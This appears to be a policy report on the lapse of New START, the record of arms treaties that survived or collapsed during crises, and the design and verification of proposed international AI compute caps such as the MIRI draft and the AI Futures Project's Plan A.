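On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. The treaty could not be legally extended again because it permitted only one extension, which Biden and Putin had already used. Putin said he wanted to prevent a new arms race and preserve some predictability (Kremlin, 2025). His condition was that the United States act "in a similar spirit" (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer did not include inspections or data.

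This is some evidence for Messmer's view. By then Putin was willing to accept the limits again, even though the war in Ukraine continued and American support for Kyiv had not ended, but he did not offer to readmit inspectors. Russia apparently still treated the war as an obstacle to verification, but no longer to limits.

Trump told a reporter in October that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally answered it. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had deliberately left Russia's ideas unanswered and concluded that neither side was bound any longer, even by the central limits.

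On the day the treaty expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine, to keep to its terms. One source said they would do so for at least six months while negotiating a new deal. An American official confirmed that they had agreed "to operate in good faith" and to start discussing an update.

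Other officials contradicted parts of this account. White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said she knew of no such deal. Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated", and wanted a new, modernised treaty. The next day Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed an "understanding" that both sides would act responsibly and needed to begin talks soon, but told reporters it was "hard to imagine any informal extension", according to Fortune (2026). The Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026) reported that when Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, was asked in mid-February about a gentlemen's agreement, he said "I know of no such agreement" and added that the matter was still in the president's hands.

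The envoys in Abu Dhabi probably discussed six months of restraint, but neither president adopted it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to think Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. This went further than his ministry had gone a week earlier.

In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026) doubted that an unwritten arrangement could restrain much. They noted that Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits without its definitions or verification, so each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. Lewis expected American submarines to go to sea with more warheads, and thought that outsiders, including the Russians, would probably not be able to tell.

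Both countries have room to add warheads quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Doubling the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles would take longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries added as many as they could, each arsenal could nearly double, though the federation thinks a full build-up is very unlikely.

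Neither country had announced an increase by the summer. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told RIA Novosti that Washington was not yet talking about adding warheads outright, but had confirmed that it was ready to use its spare capacity and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. There is also less official information to check such claims against. The Senate had attached a condition to New START requiring the State Department to assess Russia's numbers in annual reports, and NTI notes that these reports lapsed with the treaty.

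### The argument about China

The Trump administration's main reason for not continuing the limits was China. The day before they expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "it's impossible to do something that doesn't include China" because of its large and fast-growing stockpile (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. In 2023, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress warned that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of its own size. If American planners need enough warheads to deter both at once, a ceiling that was high enough to deter Russia alone may be too low.

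Some Democrats shared this Republican view. Sullivan said in 2023 that the size of China's build-up would affect which limits the United States could accept with Russia. The Biden administration repeated the point in its 2024 nuclear strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the number of targets in China was growing and that the United States should put somewhat more warheads on its existing missiles.

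Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, added the older complaint in Geneva on 6 February that New START had never covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia has far more of these weapons than the United States. DiNanno called this an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Obama, Biden and first Trump administrations had all tried and failed to negotiate limits on these weapons.

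China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, answered DiNanno the same day, saying that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia had to cut their much larger arsenals first. He urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer. As long as China refuses to take part, requiring its inclusion also prevents a treaty with Russia. Trump himself did not consistently insist on including China. In January he had told *The New York Times* that he would like China to join but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

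Others doubted that more warheads would help. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that if the United States increased its numbers, Russia and China would too, leaving the United States back where it started. Gottemoeller warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load more warheads.

The growth of China's arsenal is a good argument against another long treaty with the old ceiling, but it does little to justify rejecting one more year of restraint. China would still have had far fewer warheads than the United States at the end of that year, and American forces could not have expanded much in that time anyway. The lack of verification was a better reason to hesitate, because the United States already suspected that Russia had gone slightly over the limit and would have had to take Russia's word for another year. But accepting the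 offer would have left the United States no worse informed than refusing it, and might have given negotiators time to work on inspections.

The war in Ukraine had stopped the checks and wrecked the talks that might have produced a successor treaty while there was time to negotiate one. By the autumn of 2025, though, the war was no longer the main obstacle. Russia was offering to keep the limits, and the United States had turned its attention to China, much as it had in the last year of the INF Treaty.

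### Shenzhen

If there was a six-month understanding, it ran out in August 2026 with no negotiations under way. On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday", because replacing New START would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November Xi Jinping hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen for an unprecedented three-way meeting. In a joint statement they announced that their countries would hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the statement contained no limits, timetable or steps towards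 either.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries, along with Britain and France, had used the same wording about nuclear war in January 2022 and endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five countries' existing forum on nuclear matters had produced no tangible arms control results since 2010. Kimball wanted all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, and Washington and Moscow to resume sustained talks on a successor to New START.

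The meeting may still have brought China a little closer to talks, which it had let lapse after 2023 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In a statement before the meeting, Xi said that states should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons, but he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had said they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. If he reported this accurately, China had set a condition that Washington was unlikely to accept. By early December, no bilateral or trilateral negotiations on limits had begun.

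## Agreements that held, and others that fell, under similar strain

The ABM, CFE, INF and New START treaties all ended, which limits what we can learn from them about crises. Suppose rival states sign 20 treaties, a serious crisis hits every one, and four collapse. Someone who studies only those four will conclude that crises destroy treaties, although 16 survived. Choosing cases by their outcome and then using them to explain that outcome is called selection bias. Measuring the effect of crises also requires counting the treaties that survived one and, ideally, those that collapsed in calm years.

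Washington and Moscow have been on opposite sides of some war or confrontation for most of the time since 1972, so almost any treaty between them would have ended close to a crisis. It makes more sense to count every crisis a treaty went through. By that measure, the four treaties did better than their endings suggest, because each had already survived at least one. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Middle East war of 1973, the CFE Treaty the first Chechen war, the INF Treaty the Russian-Georgian war of 2008, and New START the annexation of Crimea.

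### Crises that treaties survived

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, sixteen months after Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the two SALT I agreements, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis (Budlong 2021), explains that the Interim Agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missiles at 1972 levels for five years. During the war, the Soviet Union armed the Arab states and the United States armed Israel. According to documents at the National Security Archive, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon on 24 October that Moscow might enforce the ceasefire alone, which prompted an American nuclear alert. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003) describes the war as a test of détente, the easing of relations that had produced SALT I.

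Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union moved to leave the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement over the 1973 war. In July 1974 they tightened the ABM Treaty by cutting the permitted sites from two to one, and when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977 both said they would keep observing it. The war was a dangerous crisis but a fairly mild test of the limits, because it gave neither government a new reason to want more missiles or missile defences. Each side also relied on its own satellites to check compliance, so there were no inspections for an angry government to cancel. The Interim Agreement's freeze was easy to keep because it covered launchers and left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile.

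SALT II never became binding, yet both sides broadly kept to it. President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It capped each country at 2,400 long-range launchers and heavy bombers, a limit due to fall to 2,250. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty. The treaty was already short of support in the Senate, so the invasion may only have ended its remaining chance of approval. Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, agreed to show what Budlong calls "mutual restraint" by staying within the limits.

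Reagan kept to the SALT II limits although he had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed". In 1985 he had an older missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the United States over a ceiling. He abandoned the limits in May 1986, after the treaty would have expired, and cited Soviet violations. That November the United States passed the ceiling of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did weaken the agreement, since the Soviet Union never had to scrap the roughly 250 launchers it would have lost if the treaty had entered into force. But the ceilings lasted more than six years after the invasion.

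The Kosovo war of 1999 was a harder test, because the two countries had far more contact to lose. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. The Russian prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, who was flying to Washington, turned his plane round over the Atlantic. Russia recalled its chief military representative to NATO and ordered the alliance's liaison officers out of Moscow, according to *Kosovo Conflict* (Nichol 1999), a report for the US Congress.

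NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia affected U.S.-Russian arms control unevenly. The Russian parliament had planned to debate START II on 2 April, but Primakov asked it to wait, and it did not approve the treaty until April 2000. Arms Control Today's *NATO Strikes Against Yugoslavia Cloud U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (1999) notes that American and British air strikes on Iraq had already sidetracked the treaty three months before the bombing. Russia's defence ministry also said it would stop working with the Pentagon on the year 2000 computer problem, which threatened early-warning systems, but talks resumed in Moscow within four weeks. On the day the bombing began, the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement that rescued a $12 billion sale of uranium from dismantled Russian warheads.

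START I, which had been in force since 1994, was barely affected. Nichol reports that the destruction of weapons under the treaty continued. He does not list its inspections among the contacts that Russia cut, which suggests, but does not prove, that they continued too. There is better evidence for a related programme, in which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet-era weapons. An American who managed part of it recalled, in an essay for the Stanley Center (2023), a US foundation, that a Russian general told him senior exchanges would stop for three months and technical visits for one.

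Russia had practical reasons to limit the damage. American spending on the manager's projects had grown from $3 million to more than $50 million a year, and Moscow was negotiating for a loan from the International Monetary Fund. It also tried to use arms control during the war, sending inspectors in May to look at NATO forces in Macedonia and Albania. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Complains of CFE Violation by NATO* (1999) reports that the inspections took place under the CFE Treaty but that Russia complained of obstruction, while Nichol writes that the host governments and NATO officials barred the Russians. Either way, Moscow was trying to use its inspection rights against its adversary during a crisis, when the information was most useful.

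Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 came closer to what later happened to New START. On 8 March unnamed defence ministry officials told Russian media that Moscow was ready to stop receiving inspectors. They said Western threats over Ukraine amounted to force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond a party's control and the treaty's only ground for cancelling an inspection. Four days later a deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, ruled out stopping inspections. Arms Control Today's *Arms Checks Unaffected by Ukraine Crisis* reports that American inspectors had been at a Russian missile base from 25 February to 1 March, while Russian troops were taking control of Crimea.

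The inspections continued. According to Brookings' *New START turns four* (2015), each side carried out all 18 that the treaty allowed in the year to February 2015, and both were on course to meet its limits when these took effect in 2018. But in 2014 SIPRI saw signs that the joint programme to secure nuclear materials in Russia, which had survived Kosovo, was winding down. Russia needed the programme's money less than it had in 1999, while it still wanted to inspect American missiles.

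In 2022 Russia shut the inspectors out. In 2014 the West had responded mainly by imposing sanctions and suspending Russia from the G8, but this time the United States was arming Ukraine. Even so, NTI's *New START Treaty* records that in March 2022, days after Russia invaded, both countries published updated figures and were still exchanging notices. Russia continued this for another year.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

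The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice that it would withdraw on 29 December 1934, three years after its army occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The treaty required two years' notice, so it lapsed at the end of 1936.

Japan did not mention Manchuria in its explanation. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* states that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Saito wrote that Japan was giving notice alone only because the other powers had refused to do so jointly, and that it had no intention of building up its navy. But that October the naval staff had already asked its designers for the ship that became the *Yamato*, a battleship of almost twice the tonnage that the treaty allowed.

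The navy's hostility to the limits was much older than the occupation. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition among staff officers in the 1920s that led to an open clash over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller warships. The change in 1934, according to Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, was that the navy demanded a drastic revision and the government took up its demand.

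The occupation of Manchuria probably made this easier. It strengthened the armed forces in Japanese politics and led Japan to leave the League of Nations in 1933, which made another break with the Western powers seem less damaging. But *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, concludes that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the occupation, and fought to regain it from 1933.

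Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the naval talks, advised Washington not to punish Japan for using a legal right. He argued that Japan's illegal act was its breach of a different treaty, on China (Davis (1934), in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Secretary of State Cordell Hull pointed out that two years remained for negotiation (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). But he also rejected in principle the equal navies that Japan wanted, because countries had different defensive needs. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

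### Open Skies and the landmine ban

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. Like New START's inspections, it gave the parties information but did not cap weapons. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 and left that November. It complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, had refused a flight over a military exercise, and kept aircraft away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

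The last complaint came out of the 2008 war. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of a country that was not a party, and Russia applied this rule to the two regions because it had recognised them as independent states. If other parties had accepted the restriction, they would have seemed to accept the recognition too. The war thus damaged two treaties over the same question of sovereignty, although the exit from this one came twelve years later and the war was at most part of the reason. The Trump administration had just left the INF Treaty, and European allies who had the same complaints about Russian restrictions wanted Washington to stay.

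Russia followed the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021. It had asked the remaining parties to guarantee that they would not share images from their flights with the United States, and was not satisfied with their answers. The Biden administration had already decided not to rejoin. The treaty still binds the other parties, but it no longer allows flights over Russia or the United States, the two countries with the most to observe.

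Five governments left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines under much more direct pressure. The defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland announced two weeks later that it planned to leave too. All five gave notice that summer, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They said the military threat from Russia had grown and they needed every means of defending their borders. Russia had never joined the convention and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced a suspension instead, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state leaving is at war.

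The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention on landmines are the clearest example of an outside crisis pushing states out of an arms agreement. No party had cheated, and nobody was using the convention as leverage in another dispute. Poland and Finland had joined only in 2012, when both already had Russia as a neighbour and knew what mines could do. Russia's war in Ukraine changed their estimate of how soon they might need them. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals.

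Unlike the other treaties, the landmine ban was a humanitarian rule that many countries adopted together, not a bargain between rivals. A state that leaves a bargain frees its rival from the same limit, which is a reason to hesitate. Finland had no such reason, because Russia was already free to lay mines.

### What the counts show

These cases are also selected, mostly from well-known treaties. Several researchers have counted agreements more systematically, but none set out to measure the effect of crises.

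For *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 at a two-day workshop in April 2026, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight of any kind, not even an agreed way to raise concerns. New agreements with verified compliance peaked at 17 in the 1990s and fell to none in the 2000s. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 fits this decline, as it had no inspections of its own. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable.

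The count shows what states have been willing to sign, but not how long the agreements lasted or whether crises ended them. Its categories are also loose in places. Wan and colleagues list SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, but its parties monitored each other's compliance with their own satellites.

Budlong compared the design of 29 nuclear agreements that had entered into force, counting those that lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. Agreements with at least one nuclear-armed member tended to last, as did those with a body for settling disputes. More surprisingly, so did agreements without verification, which seems to contradict the warning by Wan and colleagues that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse.

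The likely explanation is that different kinds of agreement come with different kinds of verification. Budlong's unverified agreements include two groups of exporting countries that keep voluntary lists of sensitive nuclear goods, and both have lasted more than 45 years. Their members are not trying to gain a decisive advantage over one another. Most of the verified treaties were between Washington and Moscow, and each feared the other would gain such an advantage. So the finding gives little reason to think that removing inspections would make a treaty between rivals last longer. How long a treaty lasts is also a generous measure of success, because both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty count as long-lived by Budlong's threshold. She also left political events out of the analysis, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in crises.

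Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, scored 22 European agreements since the First World War from 0 to 1, according to how long they lasted, whether they still operated, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. He then looked for combinations of features that went with each result. Agreements did especially badly when they set numerical limits on the national forces of rival great powers, with no outside body to run the agreement and no demilitarised zone. The four agreements of this type were the London naval treaties, a British-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty, and their average score was 0.25.

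Eight agreements in his data limited the national forces of rival great powers. Only two received the top score, and both dealt with countries defeated in the Second World War. Agreements to demilitarize a particular island or strait did much better. One of them, a 1921 convention on Åland, a group of islands between Sweden and Finland, is still in force. A compute cap between the United States and China would resemble the agreements that failed, unless the two governments gave an outside body real power over it.

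Lippert's results fit the view that such treaties are fragile, but they can't show whether crises break them. He did not include crises as a condition, and his score already counts a war between the parties against an agreement. With only 22 cases, a different judgement about one or two of them could also change the pattern. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had identical features, but only the Minsk agreements on Ukraine failed.

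*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen's doctoral dissertation, has the largest count of treaty withdrawals, with more than 4,800 between 1919 and 2019 across treaties of all kinds. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Withdrawals peaked in periods of global change such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War, which is some evidence that upheaval matters. Treaties that gave more power to outside bodies were more likely to lose members, the opposite of what Lippert's cases suggest. Dispute settlement may have lowered the risk, as in Budlong's data.

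A count of formal exits would leave out much of what happened to the treaties described here, including Russia's CFE suspension, its secret missile and the expiry of New START. The United Nations University counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914 and found that many countries eventually returned, but no country that left one of the arms treaties compared here has come back.

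### The cases side by side

The five questions used to separate cause from occasion can be asked about every case, but the second has no answer for the SALT I agreements in 1973, START I in 1999 or New START in 2014, because no party was trying to leave.

| Treaty and crisis | Did a party want out before the crisis? | Reason given for leaving | What stopped, and when | What happened to the limited weapons | What followed |
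|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held** | | | | | |
| SALT I agreements, 1973 war | No sign of it | – | Nothing | Both kept to the limits | Tighter ABM limit in 1974 |
| SALT II, Afghanistan | Many US senators opposed it | Soviet violations, in 1986 | Ratification in 1980, limits in 1986 | Ceilings broadly kept until November 1986 | START I, signed 1991 |
| START I, Kosovo | No sign of it | – | Some visits and senior contacts, briefly | Cuts continued | New START in 2010 |
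| New START, Crimea | No sign of it | – | Nothing | Both met the limits in 2018 | Extension in 2021 |
| **Fell** | | | | | |
| Washington Naval Treaty, Manchuria | Yes, Japan's naval staff | Unequal ratio | Everything, in 1936 | Japan built far larger battleships | A 1936 treaty without Japan |
| ABM, 11 September | Yes, Bush | Missile threats from other states | Everything, in 2002 | US interceptors stayed under 100, but at forbidden sites | Warhead limits only |
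| CFE, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine | Russia wanted it revised | NATO enlargement and the unratified update | Russian data and inspections in 2007, NATO's limits in 2023 | NATO far below; Russia stopped reporting | Nothing |
| INF, Crimea | Yes, Russia by 2004 | Russian violation and China | Inspections on schedule in 2001, ban in 2019 | Russia broke the ban | Nothing |
| New START, invasion of Ukraine | No; Russia extended it in 2021 | US support for Ukraine | Inspections, meetings, data, then limits | Russia near the warhead limit, perhaps slightly over | Nothing by December 2026 |
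| Open Skies, aftermath of the Georgian war | Some US officials | Russian flight restrictions | US flights in 2020, Russian in 2021 | No caps | Continues without both |
| Landmine ban, invasion of Ukraine | Little sign of it | Threat from Russia | Everything, after six months | Plans to make mines again | Nothing |

The table mostly supports the view that crises end treaties that a party already wanted to leave. Japan, the Bush administration and Russia in the INF case had all turned against a limit before the crisis came. In the crises of 1973, 1999 and 2014, neither side had done so, and the treaties lasted. The interrupted visits of 1999 and the order in which parts of New START stopped operating suggest that provisions requiring people to travel and meet are more vulnerable than numerical limits.

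Hindsight probably makes the first pattern look stronger than it was. Historians search the files of a failed treaty for early opposition and usually find some. They have less reason to search when a treaty survived, so some of the entries that record no sign of wanting to leave may only mean that nobody looked.

A government's earlier view of a treaty does not always predict whether it will keep to it. Reagan disliked SALT II but kept to its ceilings for more than five years. A government can want to be rid of a limit and still judge that its rival would gain more from lifting it. Putin agreed to the full extension of New START a year before he invaded Ukraine, and later suspended the treaty. The war also seems to have changed the minds of governments that had been content to stay in the landmine ban.

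In the last two cases the crisis changed the value of what the treaty regulated. Inspections of bomber bases became dangerous to Russia once Ukraine was attacking those bases, and mines became more valuable to Finland once a Russian invasion seemed more likely. Nothing similar happened in 1973 or 1999, when a few more long-range missiles would have been little help to either side in the Sinai or Kosovo.

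## What a compute cap would consist of

A compute cap's chances of surviving a crisis depend partly on its terms. Two proposals are detailed enough to compare with the arms control treaties. One would halt the most ambitious AI development until it is safe, possibly for decades, and the other would slow it until 2040.

### The MIRI draft

The more detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, wrote it in 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They fear that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe.

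The draft's central limit applies to training runs. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller runs without approval. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ ceiling. People could keep using those models, but the draft allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training on each.

To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and house it in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

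At a realistic pace, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the ban. Larger clusters are much faster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Hard |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
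| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in twelve days, and the drafters do not know whether anyone would find it. The cap is low enough to leave some margin for cheating. One such run would not be a disaster, since companies have already trained larger models without producing superintelligence.

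Better algorithms would gradually use up that margin. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and allows monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. This goes further than the INF Treaty, which let both sides research the missiles they could not build or test.

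The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Before a run between the two thresholds could start, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve it in writing. A party that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

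But the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could block the visit, just as a suspected state could block a finding in the CFE Treaty's consultative group. Refusing would look bad, but Russia kept inspectors out under New START even though that looked bad too.

The draft also authorises force, which none of the four arms control treaties did. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, any party may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure, and the attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. The drafters argue that such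 strikes could happen anyway, as Israel and the United States showed when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that spelling out the rules would make the threat more credible and harder to abuse. It is hard to believe that a nuclear power would accept a strike on its territory because it had signed a clause permitting it.

The withdrawal article has the usual supreme-interests clause and a notice period of twelve months, twice as long as in the ABM and INF treaties. During that year, the leaving state would have to place its registered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable under supervision. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective actions, so it could withdraw without regaining the freedom it wanted.

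The drafters admit that this would be hard to enforce. They point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build what it prohibited, and a government leaving a compute cap would presumably want to keep its chips for the same reason. A government might instead shut out inspectors and remain a party, as Russia did with New START. The withdrawal article does not mention suspension. The drafters describe stronger barriers, such as switches that would let each country disable the other's chips, but they left these out of the text.

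### Plan A and its chance of collapse

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve under a shared ceiling, and pause from 2035 at roughly the level of the best human experts. They allow superintelligence only in 2040, ten years later than the authors think it would otherwise have arrived.

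Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. Each country would send auditors to the other's chip factories, and every new chip would go to a licensed data centre that the other side could inspect. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The Plan A team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of these chips, and that if China hid the rest and used them for a secret military project, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* is more cautious, acknowledging that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still substantially uncertain.

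Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A has no fixed FLOP ceiling, and it lets the number of chips grow. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in the newsletter Aventine, argues that if chips multiply while software progress is on hold, a collapse of the deal would set off a faster and more dangerous race than if nobody had paused. The project's answer is to make the growth reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could disable the other's new chips by remote switch, or the two could build data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking its opponent's homeland. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. The MIRI draft does have a council, though either member can block it.

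Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The project's individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at all at between 3 and 15 per cent.

Friedman reports the 48 per cent without the calculation behind it, so it is hard to judge how much to trust it. If the risk were the same every year, 48 per cent over ten years would mean about 6 per cent a year, and the deal would have roughly an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives some of the history behind the general worry, noting that START and New START together lasted a few decades before the war in Ukraine, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. This is one reason the plan does not simply pause AI development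 for fifty years.

The project's estimate is roughly consistent with the record of the four arms control treaties. The limits in each lasted at least fifteen years, but "seriously impaired" is a broad category, and one or two of the four were in serious trouble within ten years. New START lost its inspections after nine years, and Russia openly exceeded the CFE Treaty's flank limits during that treaty's first decade. Four treaties are too few to confirm the estimate, and both sides had wanted all four enough to ratify them.

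### Compute compared with missiles

| | Limit on long-range missiles | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Launchers, missiles and warheads | Chips, and the operations in each training run |
| What satellites see | Silos, submarines in port and bombers, but not the warheads on a missile | Large data centres, but not what their chips are doing |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most of it |
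| Pace of change | Missiles serve for decades | Chips last a few years, and algorithms improve every year |
| Owners | Armed forces | Mostly private companies |
| States outside the deal | Took decades to catch up | Might catch up in a couple of years |

The biggest difference between a compute cap and a missile treaty is that AI chips have civilian uses. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so a single 9M729 was a violation wherever it was. Finding 10,000 AI chips in a declared data centre would not establish a violation, because companies use the same chips to run chatbots and other services. Whether there was a violation would depend on how the chips were used. Counting warheads under New START posed a similar problem, but the number of warheads on a missile rarely changes, while a data centre can switch tasks within hours.

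Compute has one advantage over missiles. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could count them as they left the factory, although most of those factories are in Taiwan. To find chips already sold, governments would have to rely on sales records and searches. The MIRI drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Private ownership means governments would have to impose the cap on their own companies. There are precedents, such as the 1998 US law requiring American companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft would let companies keep their chips and use them under supervision. Friedman thinks Plan A underestimates how hard it would be to impose a cap on companies. In the United States, Congress, the courts and the states could all obstruct a president who wanted to reorganise the industry quickly.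 China's government can direct its companies more easily, but it is badly suited to letting outsiders audit facilities with military links.

Countries outside a compute cap would become a problem sooner than China did for the INF Treaty. The MIRI drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, the next country might need a couple of years. The draft would therefore deny chips to countries that stayed out and let members keep using theirs under supervision. This gives other governments a reason to join, whereas the INF Treaty offered China no such benefit.

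### What works without inspectors

New START lost its inspections long before its limits, so it matters how much of a compute cap could still be checked without inspectors on site. The MIRI draft lists six ways to monitor what the chips in a declared data centre are doing.

1. **Inspectors on site.** These would be the first to go if relations broke down.
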